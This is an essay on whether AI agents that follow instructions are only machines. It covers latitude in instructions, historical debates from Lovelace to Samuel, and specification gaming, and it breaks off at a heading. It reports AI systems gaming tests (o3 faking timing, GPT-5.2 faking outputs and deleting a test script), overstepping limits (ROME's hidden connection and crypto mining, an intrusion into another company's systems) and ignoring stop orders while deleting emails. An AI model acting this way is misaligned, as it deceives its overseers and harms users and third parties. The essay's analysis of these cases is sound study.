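# Whether an AI system that does what humans instruct, at large scale, is only a machine

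## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In the software industry, an "AI agent" is a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions through other software, such as reading files, running programs, sending messages and placing orders. Companies now leave agents running for long stretches, and some of the results have alarmed the people responsible. In July 2026, for example, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and newspapers wrote that AI had "gone rogue".

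A common reply is that the system only did what people had set it to do. On this view, it did so much, so fast, that people lost sight of the link between the instruction and the result, but the link remained and the system is still a tool. "It will follow our directions faithfully," K. Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of the company Aganitha AI, told The New Indian Express in September 2026. Trent (2026) makes the same point in the title *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel had already written in 1960 that the "intentions" a machine seems to show are its programmer's (reprinted in Today in Science History).

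Written out as an argument, the objection looks like this:

1. Whatever the system does, it does because humans instructed it.
2. It looks autonomous only because the amount, speed and length of the work exceed what people can follow.
3. What only follows instructions is a tool.
4. So the system is a mere machine.

Some of these words need defining before anyone can judge the argument. An *instruction* is anything people use to tell a system what to do, whether program code, an objective, or a request in ordinary language. An *agent*, in philosophy, is something that acts, as opposed to something that others act through or that things merely happen to. A *tool* is something an agent uses as a means to the agent's own ends, and a *mere machine* is a machine that is not also an agent. The industry uses "AI agent" as a product category, and a product in it might or might not be an agent in the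 philosophical sense.

Steps 1 and 3 support the conclusion. Step 2 is meant to account for evidence that seems to contradict it. A system that works for an hour with nobody at the keyboard looks as if it acts by itself, and anyone who holds the conclusion must explain why. Step 2 depends on step 1, because scale can hide a link between instruction and action only if that link exists.

One weak point in the argument is the word "because" in step 1. Trent writes that in these incidents the AI does "exactly what it was told to do, or what it was allowed to do", but being told to do something is quite different from being allowed to do it. Someone who leaves a door unlocked allows strangers to walk in but hasn't told anyone to. Another weak point is the move from "tool" in step 3 to "mere machine" in step 4, which works only if nothing can be both a tool and an agent.

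### Where human instruction enters

Karthik Vaidhyanathan, who researches software engineering at the Indian institute IIIT-Hyderabad, gave The New Indian Express the example of an AI system that is told to reduce a company's computing costs and finds that shutting down certain systems is an efficient way to do it. In a slightly fuller version, with figures and details added, a company tells its AI agent to cut the computing bill by 20 per cent. Humans instruct this agent at several points, some of them long before the company gives it this task.

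The earliest is training. A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how the text might continue, using billions of numbers that are set by training rather than typed in by a programmer. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team trained an agent called ROME. They trained it first on a large body of program code and records of agents at work, then on examples to imitate, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A practice task in programming consisted of a written description, a fixed software environment and automatic tests of the result. Such tests are a *specification*, a statement of which behaviours or results count as correct. ROME's developers set up other AI agents to turn material from public code collections into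 practice tasks, including the tests, so they did not write all of the tests by hand. People therefore instructed ROME in training, but partly indirectly, through a procedure for producing instructions.

Before any request arrives, the model receives standing instructions in a text called the system prompt. The developer and the operator (the business that deploys the agent) use it to set out what the agent is for and how it should behave. The software around ROME lets people set its workflows, tools and tone in this way. It also lets them add checks, in ordinary program code, that warn of a destructive command or intercept it.

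Then the user types the request, and the loop begins. The model first outputs a call to a tool, such as one that fetches last month's bill. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model computes its next output from the longer text. Engineers call this program "scaffolding", and without it a model can produce only text. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term and counts planning, memory and tool use among the things scaffolding provides.

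Suppose the agent deletes unused storage and rents smaller machines, which saves 13 per cent, 7 points short of its target. With another query, it finds a group of servers that cost 8 per cent of the bill and have done almost nothing for four weeks. The model writes a plan that lists switching them off as an option, but those servers run the payroll on the last day of each month.

Step 1 is right that nothing would have happened without people, who chose the target, gave the agent its tools and shaped the model through training. But nobody picked out the payroll servers. They entered the plan because a trained model processed load figures returned by a tool, and by that stage most of the model's input was tool output. An instruction has *latitude* when it permits a range of behaviours and leaves the system to choose among them. "Cut the bill by 20 per cent", with no list of systems to leave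 alone, has a great deal of latitude.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). One message from a person set off around 10 actions, and sometimes more than 100. The figures come from the product's vendor, an AI model classified the decisions, and the sample leaves out agents that run with no person in the conversation, where the human share is presumably smaller. The pattern is still plausible, and it partly supports the objector, because people mostly do say what they want done. But if "instructed" means that somebody chose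 the particular action, then most of the execution in these sessions was not instructed.

### Three senses of "on its own"

People who argue about whether an AI agent acted on its own often mean different things by the phrase. The mildest meaning is *acting unsupervised*, or carrying out steps that no human chose or approved one by one. Agents do this routinely. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let every action through automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. A typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users also interrupted more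 often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users, so a person who has stopped approving each step may still be watching.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) explicitly uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. The objector can accept that AI systems are autonomous in this sense and still call them only machines, since a washing machine also runs unsupervised.

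*Acting for a goal nobody gave* is a stronger claim. A *goal* is a result that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, so that the behaviour changes when the route to the result changes. The AI agent ROME is a possible example. During training, it tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The researchers reported that no prompt contained an instruction to do either, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* notes that they also ruled out the possibility that someone had inserted an instruction into the agent's input.

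The objector can fairly reply that the mining was a side effect of reinforcement learning and not a conscious decision, as Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* stresses, and that the training objective is itself an instruction. But that objective concerned the assigned tasks, which did not require any mining. Something can also be both a side effect of training and a goal. Mining was a goal in the sense just given, conscious or not, if ROME would have changed its behaviour to keep the mining going when something blocked it, but not if it was a stray burst of commands. We can't tell which it was from the fact that the mining happened.

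The third sense, *acting against instructions*, means doing what an instruction in force forbids. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent keep deleting her emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. Such an act would count whether the cause was a command lost somewhere in the software or a disposition the model had picked up in training, though the two would need very different repairs.

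In the computing case, the senses can apply separately. If the agent switches off the payroll servers overnight and no rule protects them, it has only acted unsupervised, since the goal was the company's. If it has a standing instruction never to stop a system in use without asking, the same act goes against instructions but still serves the goal it was given. If the agent instead began to collect employees' passwords for a purpose unrelated to the bill, that would suggest a goal nobody gave it, whether or not a rule forbade the act.

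Much of the public dispute arises because people answer a claim made in one sense as if it were made in another. Trent's title uses "obedience" to answer the charge that a system acts against instructions, which leaves open whether the system pursues anything. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a scholar of technology law insists that only humans go rogue, then says that software without specified limits can be expected to pursue "all possible options to achieve its goal". The scholar thus denies that software rebels but accepts that it has a goal.

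Kanneganti illustrates faithful direction-following with an even odder example, an AI agent that has to clean a house but may enter only through the front door, which is locked. An older system stops, a more capable one looks for a spare key, and a still more capable one may try to find another way in. The last system is faithful to the cleaning task but breaks the only restriction it was given.

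### Why a machine can also be an agent

Everyone in this dispute accepts that an AI system is a machine, so the question is whether it is a "mere" machine, as the conclusion claims. If being a machine ruled out being an agent by definition, the objector would not need the first three steps.

AI research has never treated "agent" and "machine" as mutually exclusive terms. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) cite the field's traditional definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and they note that this includes a thermostat. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, define the whole field as the search for the best agent program on a given machine. A machine with k bits of storage can hold exactly 2^k different programs, so in principle one could list them all, test them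 and keep the best. Russell and Norvig add that this definition will not satisfy philosophers, who want to compare the machine with a human being.

Under the traditional definition of an agent, being a tool does not make something a mere machine, because a thermostat is both a tool and an agent. This counterexample has little value, though, because people who worry about AI agents acting on their own are not worried about thermostats.

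More recent usage is narrower and mostly a matter of degree. Kapoor and colleagues treat a system as more agentic if it pursues more complex goals without being told how, needs less supervision, or lets the model determine more of the order of steps. Staufer and colleagues decline to define "agent", but to be included in their index a product must, among other things, reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and handle requests that leave things unspecified. These criteria measure how much a person can leave to the system. The computing agent would score well on them, but an objector could accept that and still say that the ends belong to the company.

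Only the demanding definitions would support the objection. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She writes that being an agent means acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, adjusting one's own conduct as one goes) and self-reflexivity (examining that conduct). The Associated Press recently gave journalists similar advice, saying that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*).

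If both are right about present systems, the computing agent is not an agent in Margaryan's sense because it lacks something her definition requires. A machine that had all four features would qualify, and she says herself that machines are "currently" not capable of these things. Her list also does not include freedom from instructions. An electrician who wires a house exactly as the customer asked has all four features, so an objector who adopts this definition still has to explain what following instructions has to do with lacking them.

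## From Lovelace to Samuel: the claim that a machine does only what it is told

The objection starts from the claim that whatever the system does, it does because humans instructed it. People first made this claim before electronic computers existed, about a machine made of cogs and punched cards. They argued about it most sharply in 1960, over a computer program that had learned to play checkers. The programmer took the objector's side, even though the program could beat him.

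### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

In the 1830s the English inventor Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. He never finished building it. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about the engine and added long notes. The last, Note G, opens by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes her as writing that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She adds that it can follow a mathematical analysis but can't anticipate any mathematical truth.

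On this account, people have to know the procedure but not the result. In Note F, which Classics in the History of Psychology reprints, Lovelace said that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, as long as people knew the series of operations. Her example was a set of ten equations from which the engine eliminates nine unknowns. Three cards, used repeatedly, could replace 330, and in a bigger problem the same three could replace millions. She also imagined people inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and running the engine on them to get results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement". According to *Ada Lovelace and First Computer Program* (2018), she also suggested that the engine might compose music, if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could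 work on.

Lovelace's remark therefore allows for results that no human foresaw, but not for steps that no human knew how to order. That was right for the Analytical Engine, because people would have had to prepare every card. Later versions of the claim often add "only" to her wording. The philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *The Challenge to the Computer* (republished in 2022), writes that the programmed computer "does only what it is programmed to do", but he says this of completely programmed computers and treats separately the machines that people build to simulate human learning and discovery. Anyone who applies the claim to a trained language model drops Adler's restriction and needs a new argument for the broader claim.

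### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing asks whether machines can think and answers a list of objections, including one he took from Lovelace. One version of her objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replies that nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't just grow from a seed that teaching had planted. That may be so, but it shows only that people may not originate anything, not that machines do.

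Turing preferred the version of the objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people overlook this because they assume that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. His reply refutes the belief that programmers always know what their programs will do. But a machine can surprise us while doing exactly what we told it to, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies two long numbers and displays a figure we didn't expect. Lovelace had already allowed for such surprises, and Turing didn't expect them to silence his critic.

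Turing gives a better reply at the end of the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, instead of programming an adult mind. He says the machine's teacher will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, whereas in ordinary computing people want a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing saw that a learning machine sounds paradoxical, because its rules must change even though fixed rules settle how it reacts to everything. He answered that the rules that change are lesser, temporary ones, and compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. A constitution can stay the same for decades while legislatures pass and repeal laws that nobody could deduce from it.

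This reply addresses the key words of the claim, because a teacher who doesn't know what is going on inside the machine is no longer ordering each step. A driver doesn't know what goes on inside a gearbox either and is still the one driving, but some engineer knows how the gearbox works and designed it to work that way. With a learning machine, there may be no such person. Turing doesn't address the fact that the machine would have learned nothing without the teacher.

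### Wiener's attack on the saying

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) ascribed to "the man in the street" the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it is doing. Wiener rejected both claims.

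Against the saying, he pointed to a checkers program from the computer company IBM. Arthur Samuel had written it, and Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes how it worked. The program looked some moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the position, such as how many pieces the program is ahead or how freely its pieces can move. Each w is a weight, which fixes how much that feature counts. Samuel supplied the features. He also fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces, to give the program a direction in which to improve. The right values of the other weights were "unknown and unspecified", including whether a feature should count for or against a position. The program compared the score it first gave a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and changed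 the weights to bring the two closer together. By Samuel's account, the program became a better player than he was after 8 to 10 hours of play, though Wiener says it took 10 to 20.

Wiener concluded that such programs show originality, in their moves and even in the weighting that makes up their strategy. He conceded that the list of features was rigid and that the programs were clumsy at finishing off an opponent, mostly because they used the same strategy at every stage of the game. That weakness came directly from their instructions, while their strength also depended on the games they played. Wiener goes too far, though, when he says that the programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, because Samuel could still have switched off the program that beat him.

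Wiener answered this reassurance by pointing to the speed of machines. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. Anyone who reviews an AI agent's work after the fact faces the same problem. A working off switch isn't enough, because people also have to know in time that they should use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a vast stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

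The bottle factory is odd evidence against the saying that a machine does only what it is told, because its owner asked for as many bottles as possible and got them. In a 1949 draft article for *The New York Times*, which Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes, Wiener had written that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask, and an objector could readily agree. But the factory does show that a machine can follow an instruction exactly and still ruin the person who gave it, so the saying can be true without being reassuring. AI researchers now discuss close relatives of this problem as specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of a specification in a way its author did not want.

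Wiener's other argument compared machines to slaves. Owners wanted a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener thought a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master instead of obeying him. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a slave has needs that nobody gave him, and Wiener doesn't show that intelligence alone would produce such needs in a machine. It works better as a point about dependence. A master who can't follow his slave's reasoning can only accept or reject the advice, and the more he accepts, the less he is deciding, even if the slave wants nothing for himself.

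### Samuel's answer

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the extracts that Today in Science History prints, he writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer specified.

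The idea of subsidiary intentions is the strongest part of Samuel's reply, because it doesn't require anybody to have foreseen what the machine would do. Suppose his program gives up one piece to capture two. Nobody told it to make that move, but the move serves the aim Samuel gave it, and the program arrived at it by his rules. In the same way, the cost-cutting agent's plan to switch off the payroll servers derives from the company's target. If Samuel is right, we should expect Turing's surprises and Wiener's bottles from a machine with no purposes of its own.

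*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune article, gives Samuel's position at greater length. Samuel insisted that the program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. The modern objection makes the same appeal to scale in its second step. He expected programs to modify their own rules, and even machines to design more powerful machines, but he said no machine would do any of this until somebody had shown it how to proceed. He also thought that people need a higher order of understanding to make a machine intelligent than the machine itself will have, and that human control would therefore grow as machines advanced.

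That last prediction has turned out badly. Developers can now train a language model without understanding how the finished model arrives at its answers.

Samuel also says both that a machine does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed and that nothing comes out which has not been put in. These are different claims, and his own program fits the first but fits the second poorly. He put in a method for finding good weights, and the program produced good weights that he hadn't put in and, by his own account, didn't know.

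Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He much preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines are dangerous because they embody our own stupidities and shortcomings, not because they have an independent will. But Wiener's bottle factory also fits that description. The two men were closer on the danger than Samuel's tone suggests, and their real disagreement was about what a learning machine adds to its instructions.

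### Samuel's dilemma

Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Most people would side with him if those were the only options.

But the second option combines two claims, that human actions are mechanical and that the will is an illusion, and philosophers called compatibilists hold that the first can be true without the second. On a common version of their view, a person acts from her own will when the act comes from her own wants and reasoning, even if mechanical processes in her brain produce them. So a compatibilist can reject magic, believe in her own will, and still allow that a machine might some day have one, though she needn't think that any present machine does.

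Wiener's cybernetics offered another way to explain purpose. It recognised no essential difference between a person's intentional movements and those of a torpedo that follows its target, as the historian Sungook Hong explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004). It accounted for both by feedback, the use of information about results to correct the next movement. This may require far too little for something to have a purpose, but it involves no magic and doesn't treat human purposes as unreal.

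The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came closer to the option Samuel thought absurd. Burck reports their view that a human being is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and the rest depends on how he absorbs and uses what life gives him. Samuel could fairly answer that genes are nobody's instructions, whereas he wanted his program to win. That difference is real, but it concerns where a purpose came from. If a woman's parents brought her up to be a doctor, the ambition is still hers even if it came entirely from them.

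Some of the dilemma's force comes from the word "machine". The philosophical paper *Can Machines Think?* quotes a dictionary that contrasts a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. Under that definition, a machine with a will is a contradiction in terms, regardless of how checkers programs work.

Samuel also admitted a possible exception. According to Burck, he acknowledged that people may eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck also cites an estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, although his own figures of 10 billion cells with 100 connections each come to only about $10 billion. Cost and complexity are engineering obstacles, and if enough complexity could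 produce a machine that acts independently, then believing in such a machine isn't believing in magic.

One of Burck's examples is the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise letters and numbers as successful responses strengthened its connections. Today's language models are also neural networks, though they are nothing like copies of a brain. The modern objection therefore applies Samuel's reasoning to the kind of machine he was least certain about.

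### Minsky on large programs

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, rejects the belief that computers can do only what they are programmed to do. He thinks this belief confuses form with content. A programmer has to follow a language's rigid grammar precisely, but what he expresses in it can be as loose as he likes. For example, the programmer can tell a computer to try several methods and prefer whichever has worked best so far, without knowing which one that will be.

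Minsky also calls it a superstition that a programmer must formulate extremely clearly and precisely what a program should do and how. He accepts that a program is, in one sense, just a set of rules for what to do in each state of the computer. But he compares describing an advanced program this way to saying that houses are nothing but arrangements of their materials. That description of houses is true but leaves out nearly everything a person would want to know about them.

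Large programs make the problem worse. Minsky describes programs that grow through patches and fixes which their programmers only partly understand. The programmers lose track of the details and start to hope, rather than know, that the program will work. When several programmers independently add advice to the same program, there may be nobody who understands the whole. "It did what it was told" is then hard to interpret, because nobody gave the whole set of instructions as an order, although each one came from someone.

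This shows that the saying misdescribes large programs, but not that such programs have aims. After thirty years of repairs, a bank's accounting software may baffle everyone who maintains it, but it still has no aims.

### Causing a behaviour and containing it

"A machine does only what it is told" can mean that instructions *caused* everything the machine did, so that none of it would have happened without them. It can also mean that the instructions *contained* everything the machine did, in that they specified each behaviour and doing anything else would have been a mistake in carrying them out.

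When a person tells a calculator to multiply two long numbers, the instruction both causes the answer and determines what it must be, even if the answer surprises everybody. The bottle factory is similar, since making fewer bottles than it could would have been a failure to follow orders. Samuel's program is different. His instructions caused it to settle on certain weights, but it might have settled on others if it had learned from different games, and it would still have followed his instructions. The cost-cutting agent is an even clearer case. The company's target caused the agent to plan to switch off the payroll servers, but the company would have much preferred an agent that found the missing 7 per cent somewhere else, and that agent would have followed the instruction just as well.

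Leaving random draws aside, a computer that runs the same code on the same data can produce only one result. Burck is right that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". An objector may conclude that the program code contains everything, but the result also depends on the data. An opponent's moves in a game of checkers are data, and so are the load figures that led the agent to the payroll servers, but neither is an instruction. If everything that reaches the machine counts as something people put in, then the claim that a machine does only what it is told can hardly be false of any machine, and on Newell and Simon's view it would be true of people as well.

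The history supports the causal reading, since even Turing's learning machine needs a teacher and Wiener's learning programs needed programmers. But Samuel wanted a stronger conclusion, that the machine's apparent intentions are really the programmer's, and causation alone doesn't establish that, as the example of the doctor's parents shows. His idea of subsidiary intentions supports his conclusion as long as the programmer would accept the derived step as a way of getting what he wanted. It gives much less support in the case of the payroll servers. The company never chose that step and would have forbidden it if asked, so it is a stretch to call the plan the company's intention.

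People who worry about AI agents can't make their case just by showing that a system did something its instructions didn't contain. If a program is told to print a random number between 1 and 100 and prints 37, the instruction caused the 37 but didn't contain it, and the program is not an agent.

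## What an instruction settles and what it leaves to the system

Instructions differ in how much of a machine's behaviour they determine. People can give a machine every step, describe what a correct output looks like, give it a score to raise, or just ask for something in ordinary words. Each of these determines less of the behaviour than the one before, so saying that the machine did what it was told explains less of what it did.

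### Four ways to plan a delivery route

Suppose a delivery firm wants a computer to plan the route for a van with ten parcels. A programmer could write a program that sorts the addresses by postcode and sends the van to them in that order. The programmer supplies every step and the machine only carries them out. The machine makes an error if it departs from the steps, for instance because of a faulty memory chip. If following postcode order makes the van cross the city six times, that is the programmer's error.

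The firm could instead write a *formal specification*, which states a condition for correct output precisely enough for a computer to check. For example, the condition could be that the route is shorter than 100 kilometres and stops at each address exactly once. The system chooses the method and, if several routes meet the condition, picks one of them. An error is now an output that fails the condition, however the system produced it.

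A formal specification can still be the wrong one. If the firm forgets to require a stop at each address, a van that never leaves the depot passes the check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested language models by giving them a requirement and a program that didn't meet it, and having them write formal specifications. Only about a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote many more syntactically valid ones than the other two models, but only about a third of these were correct.

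An *objective* ranks outputs instead of sorting them into right and wrong. If the firm says "the shorter the route, the better", it decides how routes are compared, and the system works out how to find the shortest one it can. Errors are then a matter of degree, since a route 3 kilometres longer than the best one is worse but still a route. The reward in reinforcement learning is an objective of this kind.

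Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that in theory a fully specified goal in a given environment also determines the system's actions, except where several are equally good. With ten parcels, a computer can find the shortest route by checking all 3,628,800 possible delivery orders. But in a game of checkers or a year of business decisions, neither people nor the system can check every option, so the system does whatever its search or training has found so far.

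Finally, a dispatcher could type "Get these parcels delivered today" to a language model that has access to the firm's software. She specifies the result and little else. The system has to choose the route and interpret the request, deciding, for example, whether a parcel left with a neighbour counts as delivered or whether it may hire a second van. Nobody has written down what counts as success, so an error is whatever the dispatcher would reject, and she may not know what she would reject until she sees it.

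Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine someone telling an AI agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with beach time and "some cool experiences". In another example, an agent handles a company's sales and sells its product for half its value. The company presumably never told the agent not to, because it would never have to tell a human employee. Desai and Riedl still insist that AI agents are "fundamentally software", and they want to limit them partly through APIs, the interfaces through which one program can make requests of another. These would add strict limits to a loose instruction. For example, a booking site's interface can reject any payment above a certain sum, however the model interprets "cool".

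A loose request works only because training has already given the model habits of interpretation and response. Nobody wrote these habits down, and some of them surprise the people who trained the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where it had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

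The model's goblin metaphors came from a habit that OpenAI's reward had produced in training. No instruction mentioned goblins, and the users' requests didn't specify which metaphors to use.

### Counting what an instruction leaves open

A little arithmetic makes the idea of latitude more exact. Suppose B behaviours are possible and S of them satisfy the instruction. Then

log₂ B = log₂(B/S) + log₂ S

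The instruction settles log₂(B/S) bits and leaves log₂ S bits to the system. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities.

Five different numbers can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. An instruction to sort them from smallest to largest allows only one of these, so it settles log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, and leaves log₂ 1 = 0 bits to the system.

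The instruction "Switch off any three of these ten servers" permits all (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 ways to choose three servers. It therefore settles log₂(120/120) = 0 bits and leaves log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits to the system. The first task also has 120 possible behaviours, but its instruction permits only one of them.

These figures depend on how we describe the possibilities. If the system could also have switched off any other number of servers, including none, there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and the instruction settled 3.1 bits by fixing the number at three. It still leaves 6.9 bits, because adding forbidden behaviours to the list doesn't change how many are permitted. But if the order in which the three servers go off matters, there are 720 permitted behaviours and the latitude rises to 9.5 bits. For an instruction like "cut the computing bill by 20 per cent", nobody could list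 the behaviours, so the formula defines the latitude but can't be used to calculate it.

Bits also don't measure importance. Suppose two of the ten servers run the payroll, and the company adds "but leave those two alone". That leaves 56 ways to choose three servers, so the latitude falls from 6.9 bits to 5.8. The added instruction removes only about 1.1 bits of latitude, even though it protects the payroll.

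The latitude an instruction leaves gives a system room to pursue a goal, but is not evidence that it pursues one. A system that chose the three servers at random would settle all 6.9 bits left open by the instruction, yet have no more of a goal than a program that prints a random number. A stronger sign of a goal would be if the system always picked the three idlest servers and changed its choice when the load shifted. Formal measures of goal-directedness are designed to detect this sort of pattern.

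Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) separate the two in the same way in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They list underspecification and goal-directedness as separate characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, along with direct impact on the world and long-term planning. *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that people give it without being told concretely how. Casper and colleagues later adopted the list for their index of AI agents.

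Chan and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and compile the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and its user wouldn't need to specify which papers are relevant, or even be able to. They use this example to challenge a definition of algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer", which they accept for many purposes but think misleading for systems that learn. They also distinguish agency from bugs, since a system that uses its latitude badly may be working exactly as its developers built it to.

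People give systems latitude because they benefit from it. Korinek and Balwit explain that a person who delegates a task to a more capable or better informed agent benefits only if the agent is free to use its abilities. That freedom also causes problems when the agent's goals differ from the person's.

### Outputs and results in the world

An instruction can specify an output or a result in the world. "Print the number 20" specifies an output, which anyone can check by looking at what the machine printed. "Bring this room to 20 degrees" specifies a result, and whether the machine achieves it depends on the weather, the heater and whether somebody left a window open.

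This difference forces the system to choose the means. Running the heater for an hour will bring the room to 20 degrees on one day and to 26 on another, so nobody can write down the correct action in advance, and the system has to select actions by the effects they will have in that day's conditions. Some actions will only prepare for others, such as adding fuel before running the heater. Anything that affects the result becomes a possible means, including things the person giving the instruction never thought of. If the instruction is to reach a certain thermometer reading, for example, holding a match under the thermometer would also satisfy it.

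A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so nobody worries that it will choose a harmful way to warm a room. An AI agent with access to a company's software has far more means to choose from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that optimises road traffic. Its designers might have assumed, without thinking about it, that the traffic-routing software has no security holes, and a clever enough system could find one and use it. The system might also nudge drivers to choose destinations that are easier to reach. Both examples follow from asking for a result and leaving the means open.

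An instruction can change from one type to the other without being reworded. "Write a program that passes these tests" sounds like a specification over outputs, but if the tests are files on the computer the agent is working on, "the tests pass" is also a result in the world, which the agent can bring about by editing the tests.

### Specification gaming

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of *specification gaming*, where a system meets only the letter of its specification. Researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. They assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and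 went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

That agent knew nothing about boat races, so it couldn't tell that circling in a lagoon was a strange way to win one. Newer systems can recognise when their behaviour departs from what the user wants. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a task that required OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The model's program instead looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and disabled part of the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked the model ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. These answers don't reveal what produced the earlier behaviour, but they do show that the model could work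 out what the user wanted.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In METR's main set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs. In another set, where it could usually see the whole scoring program, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one task it cheated in every run. METR thinks the visible scoring program may be the reason, though those tasks were perhaps also harder.

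*SysAdmin* (2026) reports similar behaviour from a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. In one task, the model failed to build the database program SQLite from its source code. It then read the test file, wrote a fake program that printed the outputs needed to pass the tests, and added dummy files to pass the remaining checks. In another task, it deleted the test script after 15 turns of trying to set up a server. The first case is the clearer example of gaming, because deleting the script would not satisfy most specifications even if they were read literally.

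### Goal misgeneralisation

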